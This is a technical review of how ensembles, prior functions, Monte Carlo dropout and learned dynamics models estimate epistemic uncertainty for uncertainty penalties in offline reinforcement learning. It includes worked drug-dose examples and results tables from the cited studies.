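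The ensemble still gets the proportions right, giving familiar inputs no penalty and doubling the penalty for an input twice as far in the unseen direction. If someone believed, before seeing any data, that the true weights had a standard deviation of τ, their correct uncertainty would be the same expression with τ in place of α. Multiplying λ by τ/α would therefore correct the scale.

But a designer can't estimate τ from the records for a feature that never varies. They could guess it from the weights that the data do determine. Here, a guess based on w₁ = 2 would give a penalty of 6, which covers only a fifth of the error. In a real network, members also disagree a little on familiar inputs, so a λ of 100 would magnify those differences too. After weight decay, the factor needed is closer to 15,000.

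This example also fits poorly with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data could reduce, because millions more records with x₂ = 0 would not reduce the uncertainty here. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. An agent that departs from the logged behavior will often face the second kind.

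### From linear models to neural networks

Training usually changes a neural network's predictions even in regions without data, because the same weights affect familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The change depends largely on the network's architecture, and ensemble members normally share the same one. If that architecture leads them all to extend the observed pattern in the same way, they will agree even where the pattern no longer holds.

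*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that disagreement among ensemble members involves no comparison with the training inputs. It can detect an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond differently to it, and developers have to check that case by case. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) traces the disagreement to random initialization and adds that more sophisticated processing of the members' predictions doesn't change its source.

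Graph neural networks, which predict something about each item in a network partly from its neighbors, are a recent example. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained members converge to very similar functions. In classification tasks, their disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. The members still agreed on shifted inputs where their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the standard likelihood score there by less than 3%. On one of the datasets, a different kind of model that assigned much more epistemic uncertainty scored better, which suggests that the members' agreement there wasn't simply due to a lack of epistemic uncertainty.

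Young shows that training can also remove disagreement by teaching every ensemble member the same best prediction. In this setup, all the data come from one location, where the labels are fair coin tosses. At a second location, the label is 1 in either 90% or 10% of cases, depending on a hidden fact that the data give no information about. When networks train across many such problems, their best prediction for the second location is 50%, and they all learn to give it. In an experiment with eight small networks, the disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

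A prediction of 50% is reasonable here, but a penalty based on disagreement treats the second location like the first, where the odds are known. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly, half the members would predict 90% and the other half 10%. This result applies to networks trained on many related problems, whereas an ordinary ensemble is trained on a single dataset and is closer to the linear example. Young places most practical ensembles between the two.

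### Confidence far from the data

Neural networks can be highly confident even when an input is extremely unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common type of classifier, built from units called ReLUs that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If you start from almost any input and keep scaling it up, the classifier's confidence approaches 100%.

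The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, within each of which every class's score is a linear function of the input. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, a line running outward must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit. The probabilities depend exponentially on that gap, so the leading class's probability approaches 1.

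For example, if the scores of two classes rise by 2 and 1.5 per unit of distance, the gap between them is half the distance. Confidence in the leading class therefore rises from 73% at a distance of 2 to 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20, even though there is no additional evidence for that class.

This is a property of the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analyzed radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centered on the training points. Far from the data, all the bumps fade to zero, so every class gets the same probability.

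To measure how far from the training data an image must be, they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. The multiplied values often exceed the valid range for pixels, so the theorem doesn't directly cover real photographs. Networks can be overconfident about those too. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on the house number photographs was 80%.

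Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 26%. The average stayed at 76% on photographs from a related dataset with different categories, so the training helped only on images that didn't resemble the training set. The theorem still applies to the retrained networks.

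Far from the training data, each ReLU classifier in an ensemble gives one class a probability near 1, but the members may predict different classes, so the ensemble isn't necessarily overconfident. If three of five members predict one class and two predict another, the averaged prediction is about 60–40 and the disagreement is large. If all five predict the same class, the disagreement is close to zero. Even if an independent coin toss decided between two classes for each member, all five would agree in one of every sixteen directions away from the data, on average. Members trained on the same data will probably agree more often than that.

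When ReLU networks predict numbers, each network's prediction eventually follows a straight line, so their disagreement usually grows with distance from the data. That is more reassuring, but the error can grow faster than the disagreement if the true relationship curves. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. The spread of five networks that each predicted a single number was a worse estimate of uncertainty than the one from an ensemble whose members also predicted a variance. But the predicted variance doesn't measure disagreement, and outside the range of the data it is also an extrapolation.

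### Adding a random function that training cannot erase

Osband and colleagues proposed a simple repair. Each member of the ensemble becomes a sum of two networks,

fₖ(x) + β · pₖ(x).

The second network, pₖ, has random weights that never change. Training adjusts only fₖ, so that the sum fits a noisy or resampled copy of the data. The designer chooses the scale β. Where there are data, fₖ learns to compensate for pₖ, and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing makes fₖ compensate, so the random functions remain and the members disagree. Osband and colleagues call pₖ a prior function because it represents beliefs held before seeing any data.

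In the drug example, suppose each member's fixed part has a random weight on x₂ with a standard deviation of 10. The disagreement at x₂ = 3 is then about 30, which matches the error. Longer training doesn't reduce it, because weight decay shrinks only the trainable part. Osband and colleagues prove that for linear models with normally distributed noise and prior beliefs, a version of this procedure produces exactly the spread given by Bayes' rule.

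Prior functions were tested on agents that explore. In one task, the agent moves left or right N times, and each move to the right carries a small penalty. Only moving right every time earns the large reward, so an agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts to learn it. The experiments used ensembles of 20 networks on problems of up to N = 60. With prior functions, the learning time grew roughly as N³. Ensembles without them failed to scale to large problems, as did ensembles whose weights were pulled back toward their starting values. On a harder version of the classic task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward.

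These results are impressive, but they concern exploration, which Levine and colleagues argued is the easier use of uncertainty estimates. In the drug example, the disagreement was large enough for a penalty only because the standard deviation of 10 was chosen with knowledge of the true weight. With a standard deviation of 1, the disagreement would be 3 and the error would still be 30. Someone has to choose this scale, and the data provide no information about it, for the same reason that they provide none about τ. Osband and colleagues leave open what kinds of prior function suit deep reinforcement learning.

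The method also assumes that fₖ doesn't cancel pₖ outside the data. To fit the data, fₖ has to learn an approximate negative of the random function pₖ, and it may extend that negative into nearby regions. The members would then agree beyond the edge of the data with no more justification than before.

### How ensembles fare when the inputs shift

None of this shows how often ensembles fail on realistic data. The best-known comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), which predates today's large models. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. Their main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. An error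 of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

The figures below, from Ovadia and colleagues, summarize this error across the distorted test sets. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the sets exceeded. Recalibration rescales a network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with random units switched off each time, and averages the results.

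| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble did best where calibration was hardest. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, its error was less than a third of the single network's. Five members provided most of the gain. Recalibration on held-out data worked well under mild distortion but much less well when distortion was severe, so a penalty weight set only on held-out records may be unreliable for data that differ greatly from those records.

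Ensembles still got worse as the distortion increased, like every other method, and they weren't always the best method. On ad-click data, the ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, slightly above the single network's 0.097. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unseen classes. The ensemble did best on this test, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

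Ovadia and colleagues measured the calibration of the averaged prediction, which reflects both the disagreement among the networks and the uncertainty in each network's own prediction. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty uses only the disagreement, so their results are only indirect evidence of how reliable such a penalty is.

### Whether disagreement adds anything

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two parts. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members, and compared their results on familiar test images with their results on shifted ones. Some shifted images came from other collections and some were artificially distorted, but all belonged to categories the networks had learned.

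As hoped, the networks disagreed more on the shifted images, but individually they were also less sure about those images. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were, on average, equally unsure. The difference in disagreement then almost disappeared, and in every case it was either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

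If that holds generally, a penalty on disagreement will be the same for an unfamiliar input and a familiar but ambiguous one whenever a single network finds them equally hard. Distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty was supposed to prevent this mistake, and Abe and colleagues advise caution about using ensembles to separate the two.

They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The two improved on a single small network for much the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones. On this evidence, disagreement among ensemble members about an image mostly indicates how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

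Abe and colleagues matched single networks to ensembles by their performance on familiar data, and found that the match carried over to shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks and saw no improvement under medium or heavy distortion. The two findings are compatible, because doubling a network's width doesn't guarantee better predictions. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve predictions.

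Their results come from image classifiers, whose outputs already express doubt. A network that predicts only a single number, such as a Q-value, expresses none, so disagreement may be the only signal available. It did work on Ni and colleagues' slot machine, where it singled out the arm without data. (How ensembles of Q-values behave in larger problems is a separate matter, since their members also learn from one another's or their own predictions.)

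### Larger networks may disagree less

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reports that disagreement shrinks as networks grow, and offers a possible explanation.

When the members of an ensemble are themselves ensembles, they disagree less, because averaging cancels random differences. If the predictions of independent networks have a standard deviation of 1, averages of 12 networks have a standard deviation of about 0.29. Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them fell sharply, even on images of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on. The disagreement also became a slightly worse guide to which images were unfamiliar. Kirsch notes that this modest loss is about as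 large as the gap between the best detection methods and simple baselines.

Kirsch's hypothesis is that a wide network already works like an average of many smaller ones. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, with the same collapse. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks, at several widths, on handwritten digits. The wider networks were about as accurate as the narrow ones but disagreed less, on both digits and unfamiliar images. Kirsch also extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide network, and their disagreement came close to that of a full ensemble of the same width. This suggests that the diversity is still present inside the network and that averaging hides it, although Kirsch says the experiments don't prove that this is the cause.

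Disagreement can shrink and still be useful. On the handwritten digits, it became slightly better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images as the networks widened. Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment Kirsch reproduced, had found the same on digits, but on CIFAR-10 the separation became markedly worse. If only the size of the disagreement changes, the danger is in keeping a threshold or λ chosen for smaller networks. In the example of the two doses, suppose larger networks cut every uncertainty to a fifth. Dose B's falls from 8 to 1.6, so a threshold of 2 no longer rejects it. With λ = 1, its penalized value rises from 4 to 10.4, against 4.9 for dose A, and the agent picks the fatal dose. Raising λ to 5 restores the original choice. If disagreement also becomes worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar actions, a larger λ is not enough.

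The newest evidence on size is more encouraging. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) studies how disagreement in ensembles of language models changes with the amount of data, the size of the model and the length of the text it can draw on. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a portion visible as disagreement and an invisible portion. Both shrink with scale, but the invisible portion shrinks faster, so disagreement captures a larger share of the total. So when disagreement falls with scale, part of the fall can reflect a real drop in uncertainty. The paper also finds that at larger scales, splitting a fixed number of parameters among several models becomes competitive with putting them all into one.

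When disagreement grows as a share of the error overall, a penalty becomes more reliable only if that share also grows for the actions the policy might choose. In the drug example, the disagreement at x₂ = 3 is 1% of the error before weight decay, and adding more records without the drug would never raise that share.

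## What dropout measures and what it misses

Training an ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much compute as training one. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network instead. That spread shows how strongly a prediction depends on particular units in the network, which can be a poor guide to how much data supports the prediction.

### Switching units off at random

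Dropout began as a training technique. For every record, it switches off each unit with probability p, so the network can't rely too heavily on any single unit. Ordinarily, all the units stay on once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching them off. To assess a new input, the program makes T predictions, with a different random set of units off each time. The average serves as the prediction and the variance as the epistemic uncertainty.

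*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave the main argument for reading this variance as uncertainty. Bayesian statistics assigns a prior probability to every possible setting of a network's weights, then uses the data to update these into posterior probabilities. If settings with high posterior probability make different predictions, the data leave the answer uncertain. The posterior of a neural network is too complicated to compute, so researchers often use variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior.

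In the family that corresponds to dropout, the weights leading out of each unit are either all at their learned values or all zero, and chance decides this separately for each unit. The search then minimizes the sum of two terms:

average misfit to the data under random switching + distance from the prior.

A single random draw per record gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and dropout training already uses this estimate as its loss. The second term is approximately a multiple of the squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay. So training a network with dropout and weight decay approximately carries out the search, and switching units off afterwards draws samples from the result.

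In early tests on ten regression datasets, dropout gave a higher test likelihood than two specialized Bayesian methods on all ten. Gal and Ghahramani also trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them extrapolate. The predictions were wrong, but with ReLU units their spread grew with distance from the data, as it should. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread stayed bounded.

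Training optimizes for the member of the family closest to the posterior, but even that member may be far from it. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) makes the general point that the choice of family limits how good the approximation can be. Dropout's family is narrow because each weight can take only two values, one of which is zero.

### One weight, any amount of data

Suppose a model predicts w · x from a single input, and dropout switches that input off with probability p. Standard implementations divide by 1 − p when the input is on, to keep the average at w · x. The variance is then

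p / (1 − p) · (w · x)².

With a dropout rate of p = 0.1, a learned weight of 2 and an input of 3, the model predicts about 6.67 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 2 whether the model learned the weight from ten records or ten million, because the formula doesn't contain the number of records. If each record has an input of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the textbook uncertainty at an input of 3 is 3 / √N, or about 0.95 for ten records and 0.001 for ten million.

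Osband and colleagues prove more generally that, with a fixed dropout rate and fixed weight decay, training any network on many copies of a dataset gives the same spread as training it on one copy. This is because dropout training minimizes an average over the records, and copying every record leaves the average unchanged. They call this lemma somewhat contrived, since copies aren't new evidence. But when they trained a small network on growing amounts of data, its dropout spread didn't shrink toward zero either.

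They also analyze a model that estimates an average by adding up d units. Its standard deviation is always the same fraction of its estimate, √(p / ((1 − p) · d)), which is about 3.3% for 100 units and p = 0.1. If an agent valued each action with such a model, an uncertainty penalty would be nearly useless, because it would lower every positive value by the same percentage and leave their order unchanged. With λ = 1, the doses estimated at 5 and 12 would score 4.83 and 11.6, and the agent would still pick the fatal one.

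### No spread on an unseen feature

Too much uncertainty about familiar actions mainly makes an agent overly cautious. The same formula can also underestimate uncertainty about unfamiliar actions, which is more dangerous. In the earlier drug example, the outcome was 2x₁ − 10x₂, and x₂, the amount of the drug, was zero in every record. Suppose the model has learned a weight of 2 for x₁ (ignoring the slight shrinkage dropout would cause) and still has a random starting weight of 0.1 for x₂. For a patient with x₁ = 3 who gets no drug, the standard deviation is 2. For the same patient with x₂ = 3, it is 2.0025, although the prediction is now wrong by about 30. Once weight decay has shrunk the x₂ weight to zero, the two standard deviations are identical.

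An ensemble's estimate was also too small here, but it was higher for the drug, so a larger λ could help. Dropout gives the two patients the same penalty at any λ.

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, derives formulas for linear models that allow an exact comparison between dropout's uncertainty and the correct posterior uncertainty. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, the correct posterior standard deviation of the drug's effect at x₂ = 3 is 3, because the data leave the uncertainty about the drug's weight unchanged. The best dropout approximation sets that weight to 0, so switching it on or off makes no difference and the spread of the estimated effect is 0.

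Larger networks don't always fail like this. An unfamiliar input can strongly activate units that have large outgoing weights, which makes the spread grow. This probably happened with the ReLU networks on the carbon dioxide data. But how strongly a unit responds depends on the architecture and on what the network has learned from other inputs.

### Learning the dropout rate

One way to address the first problem is to adjust the dropout rate to the data. *Deep Insights* shows that in the linear case, the best rate falls to zero as data accumulate, and the spread disappears with it. In deeper networks, for two of three assumed noise levels, the dropout rates that scored well on the variational objective also predicted new data well. At the third, a rate of 0.5 scored better than no dropout, although the network predicted better without it. With a thousand times as much data, the objective was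 a good guide again.

Trying out many rates is also impractical for an agent that is still learning. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall replace the on/off switches with continuous ones, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. They report that this improves calibration. Osband and colleagues accept that it improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, but point out that there is no guarantee of how quickly the approximation improves or how large the remaining error is.

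A learned dropout rate can remove unnecessary penalties on familiar actions, but it can't create a spread where the weight is zero. It may make that problem worse. If one rate applies to a whole layer, plentiful data on familiar inputs will lower that rate for every unit, including those that matter mostly for unfamiliar inputs. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the uncertainty in all these variants still comes from removing information.

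### The gap between two clusters

Unfamiliar inputs can also lie between familiar ones. Suppose every driver in a dataset avoids an obstacle by steering left (x = −1) or right (x = 1). Steering straight ahead (x = 0) would hit it, so a useful penalty would be highest at 0.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that some dropout networks can't produce such a penalty. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and each unit is switched on or off independently, so the variances simply add up:

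variance at x = sum over units of (variance of the unit's outgoing weight) · (unit's output at x)².

The square of a ReLU unit's output is convex, so its curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. A sum of convex curves is also convex, so the variance at any point between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of their variances. If the variance is low for steering left and for steering right, it must also be low for driving straight ahead.

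The estimated uncertainty can even be lower for an unfamiliar action than for familiar ones. Suppose one unit outputs x for right turns, another outputs −x for left turns, and both outgoing weights have a variance of 1. The total variance is then x², which is 1 for the two familiar maneuvers (x = 1 and x = −1) and 0 for the crash (x = 0).

This limit applies to every distribution in the family, so no choice of prior or training method can avoid it. Exact Bayesian inference doesn't have this limit. Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points and compared dropout with two much more accurate ways of computing the posterior. Both methods gave markedly more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than near the data, while dropout gave about the same uncertainty in the gap as at the clusters.

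With two or more hidden layers, the limit no longer holds. Foong and colleagues prove that such networks, given enough units, can approximate any continuous pattern of predictions and variances over a bounded region as closely as desired. But training doesn't necessarily find the right pattern. In their experiments with deeper networks, dropout's standard deviation in the gap was often about a tenth of what it should have been, and adding layers didn't help. When they started from networks that already showed the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it, so at least part of the problem is the objective that training minimizes.

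If dropout also applies to the inputs, depth doesn't restore full flexibility. No matter how deep the network is, its uncertainty can't be near zero for two inputs at once if its predictions for them differ greatly. This is a serious handicap for a Q-network, which should have low uncertainty about both a familiar good action and a familiar bad one.

Most of these tests used small problems with few dimensions, where inputs often lie between others. Foong and colleagues also tried a dataset on ship engines with 14 input variables. They started each method with five records and added 50 more, always choosing the one with the highest uncertainty estimate. Compared with choosing records at random, this cut the near-exact Bayesian method's prediction error from 0.12 to 0.04, but raised the error of dropout with one hidden layer from 0.22 to 0.69. With two to four layers, dropout did about as well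 as random selection. Dropout performed poorly partly because its uncertainty estimates stayed high for clusters that had already been sampled heavily, which is the failure that Osband and colleagues describe.

### Dropout in offline reinforcement learning

Despite these objections, dropout has improved an offline agent. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) introduced UWAC. It builds on BEAR (Kumar and colleagues, 2019), which keeps the policy close to actions that the data support. For each record, UWAC makes 100 dropout predictions of the next action's Q-value and divides the record's training loss by their variance. It weights the policy's objective in the same way.

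Weighting by variance, unlike subtracting a penalty, doesn't lower the target. If dose B's estimated value is 12 and its variance is large, the network learns less from that target but still trains toward 12. Weighting helps only if other records lower the estimate or BEAR's constraint steers the policy away from dose B.

Wu and colleagues first checked whether the variance is higher in unfamiliar situations. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft after deleting every record from the left side of the landing area, and the variance was higher on the left. For a simulated walking robot, they compared recorded actions with random ones, and the random action had the higher variance about 84.5% of the time. A perfect detector might not score 100%, because many of the random actions resembled recorded ones. But random actions are an easy test, as noted earlier.

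They then trained agents on standard datasets for three simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data are all the data collected while training that policy. The table averages Wu and colleagues' reported scores across the three robots.

| Data | UWAC | BEAR | MOReL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
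| Random | 17.5 | 14.6 | 38.8 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 64.3 | 51.0 | 71.8 | 29.4 |
| Medium-replay | 37.7 | 30.5 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Medium and expert | 120.6 | 63.3 | 85.9 | 43.9 |
| Expert | 128.2 | 108.2 | – | – |

UWAC beat BEAR on 13 of the 15 datasets, with the largest advantage when the data included expert behavior. On the other data, MOReL, which uses an ensemble of dynamics models, did better on average. UWAC also did well on tasks where a simulated robotic hand learns from a few human demonstrations. On the pen-twirling task, it scored 65.0 and BEAR scored −1.0, although an older method, BCQ, reached 68.9. UWAC's Q-values stayed stable on these tasks, while BEAR's often exploded, and BEAR's performance collapsed when they did.

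Further experiments show that the gains came from the weighting. With dropout but no weighting, the agent did worse than plain BEAR. When Wu and colleagues replaced dropout with an ensemble, the results on the robotic hand were very similar. The experiments therefore support weighting by uncertainty more than they support dropout in particular.

UWAC may also work partly because it restrains exploding Q-values, whether or not the action is familiar. If dropout's standard deviation is roughly proportional to the estimate, as in the model that adds up units, then a Q-value that grows a hundredfold gets a variance 10,000 times larger, and dividing by that variance would restrain its growth. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

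The variance also may not reflect uncertainty about later steps. Suppose one state always leads to a second state whose value is uncertain. Osband and colleagues show that if the two values vary independently during training, minimizing the squared difference between them moves the first state's value toward the average of the second's but doesn't carry over any of its uncertainty. An action that leads to unfamiliar states several steps later can then look safe.

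Later methods have mostly kept weighting or penalizing by uncertainty but replaced dropout. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) weights recorded actions by the disagreement within a bootstrapped ensemble to cope with corrupted data. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticize UWAC for still depending on a constraint that keeps the policy near the data. The networks in their ensemble share most of their weights, so it takes little more computation than a single network, and they report that it handles unfamiliar actions better than dropout does. If that holds up, dropout loses much of its computational advantage over ensembles.

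### Dropout, ensembles and Laplace approximations

Recent reviews generally rank dropout below ensembles. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes dropout as practical but coarse. Dropout often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and its estimates are sensitive to the dropout rate and the architecture. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which ensembles were better than dropout and two related methods at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Ensembles also did better on the harder of Ovadia and colleagues' tests.

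*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) relays an explanation for why ensembles tend to beat Bayesian approximations. Many very different settings of a network's weights can fit the same data. Common variational methods explore small variations around one of these settings, while ensemble members that start from different random weights can end up at different ones.

Dropout's ranking also depends on how researchers set it up. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares 14 methods, including dropout at rates of 0.1 and 0.5. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) uses 0.3 in one layer and 0.2 in the next, and *Position* (2025) uses 0.2 throughout. In the one-weight example, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 while keeping the learned weight at 2 triples the standard deviation from 2 to 6, although the evidence hasn't changed. A penalty weight chosen for one rate would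 therefore be wrong for the other.

The Laplace approximation also estimates uncertainty from a single trained network. It places a bell curve around the learned weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss. In the drug example, changing the weight on x₂ doesn't affect the fit, so only the prior limits the curve's width in that direction. With the same prior as before, the method gives the correct Bayesian uncertainty of 3. This is only a tenth of the error, but unlike dropout's spread, it differs between the treated patient and the untreated one.

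*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a version of the method also did well in the gap between clusters, far better than mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent bell curve and has a limitation similar to dropout's. Measuring the curvature of the loss in every direction takes a lot of computation for a large network. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* and *Can we trust our models?* both apply the approximation only to the last layer. That takes much less computation, but if the earlier layers have learned to discard x₂, the last layer has no information about whether the patient took the drug.

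## How learned dynamics models misjudge their own errors

A dynamics model has an easier task than a Q-network, because every record in the dataset contains the state that came next, whereas a Q-network partly computes its own targets. This is one reason Yu and colleagues measured uncertainty in the dynamics model. Ensembles were well established for ordinary prediction, while uncertainty estimates for Q-values had performed poorly. Penalties based on dynamics models do track the models' real errors fairly well, and they have improved many policies. But a later experiment with an error-free model suggests that much of the improvement on the standard benchmark came from fixing a different problem.

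### Training on imagined steps

Most of these methods build on MBPO, an algorithm that Janner and colleagues published in 2019. It trains several networks on the recorded transitions. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the next state, and usually for the reward too. To create a rollout, the program starts from a recorded state, lets the current policy choose an action, and samples the next state from one randomly chosen network's prediction. After k steps, often five or fewer, it starts again from another recorded state. The policy and its Q-networks train on a mix of simulated and recorded steps.

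Yu and colleagues tested MOPO's penalty on 12 datasets from D4RL, the standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. The average score, on the same scale as the UWAC results, was 36.7 with the penalty and 23.5 without it, and the penalty helped on 11 of the 12 datasets. It also helped on a task that was not demonstrated in the data. The agent had to learn to jump as high as possible while running, using recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward, compared with 2,971 for a policy trained without the penalty and 4,017 for one trained with it.

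The exception among the 12 was a Hopper dataset that includes expert behavior. MOPO scored 23.7 on it, the same method without the penalty scored 56.0, and copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance when the data contain it.

### What the penalties measure

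μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation that network i predicts for the next state. If the state has several components, these are vectors, and ‖·‖ denotes their length. The table lists three common penalties and their values for the earlier example, in which five networks predicted means of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, each with a variance of 9. The last column gives the values if all five means are 5.

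| Penalty | Formula for u(s, a) | Means of 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | All means 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | largest ‖σᵢ‖ | 3 | 3 |
| MOReL | largest ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ over all pairs | 2 | 0 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | √(average of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − (average of μᵢ)²) | 3.07 | 3 |

MOReL's penalty measures only disagreement between ensemble members. The ensemble standard deviation combines this disagreement with predicted noise. MOPO's penalty uses only the predicted noise, which is nominally aleatoric. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) labels it "max aleatory". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, instead describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and estimated from disagreement, which doesn't match MOPO's formula.

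An aleatoric penalty looks like a mistake, since its purpose is to detect ignorance. It can still work because of how a network learns σ. For each component of the next state, training minimizes

log σ + (prediction error)² / (2σ²),

and the best σ for a group of similar inputs is the typical size of the error on them. The formula doesn't distinguish between errors that come from randomness and errors that come from a poor fit. The simulated robots in these benchmarks are deterministic, so the true noise is zero, and whatever σ remains reflects the network's own failure to predict.

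Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that captured both kinds of uncertainty, and they used the largest σ rather than the average to be more cautious. When outcomes are partly random, the penalty would also fall on familiar but unpredictable actions, such as pulling the familiar arm of Ni and colleagues' slot machine. Where there are no data, there are no errors for σ to match, so each network extrapolates σ as it does the mean. The networks may extrapolate σ differently, in which case the maximum indirectly reflects some of their disagreement.

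*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MOPO's formula but warns that predicted returns and uncertainties may not match the true dynamics in out-of-distribution regions. Its method trains a set of policies that weigh return against uncertainty differently, rather than fixing λ, and chooses among them at each state once the agent can interact with the environment.

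### Comparing penalties with real errors

An offline agent can't check its model against the real environment, but researchers working with simulated robots can. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) used the simulator to compare six penalties with the models' actual errors.

In a transfer test, researchers trained models on one dataset and tested them on data that other policies had collected with the same robot. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and selected the five whose imagined returns most exceeded their real ones. For every imagined step, they put the simulator into the imagined state, took the same action, and measured how far the real next state was from the predicted one.

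The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error. A correlation of 1 means the penalty ranks the steps in the same order as the squared error, and 0 means no relation. The last two penalties compare the networks' full probability distributions in more complicated ways.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
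|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| MOReL | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

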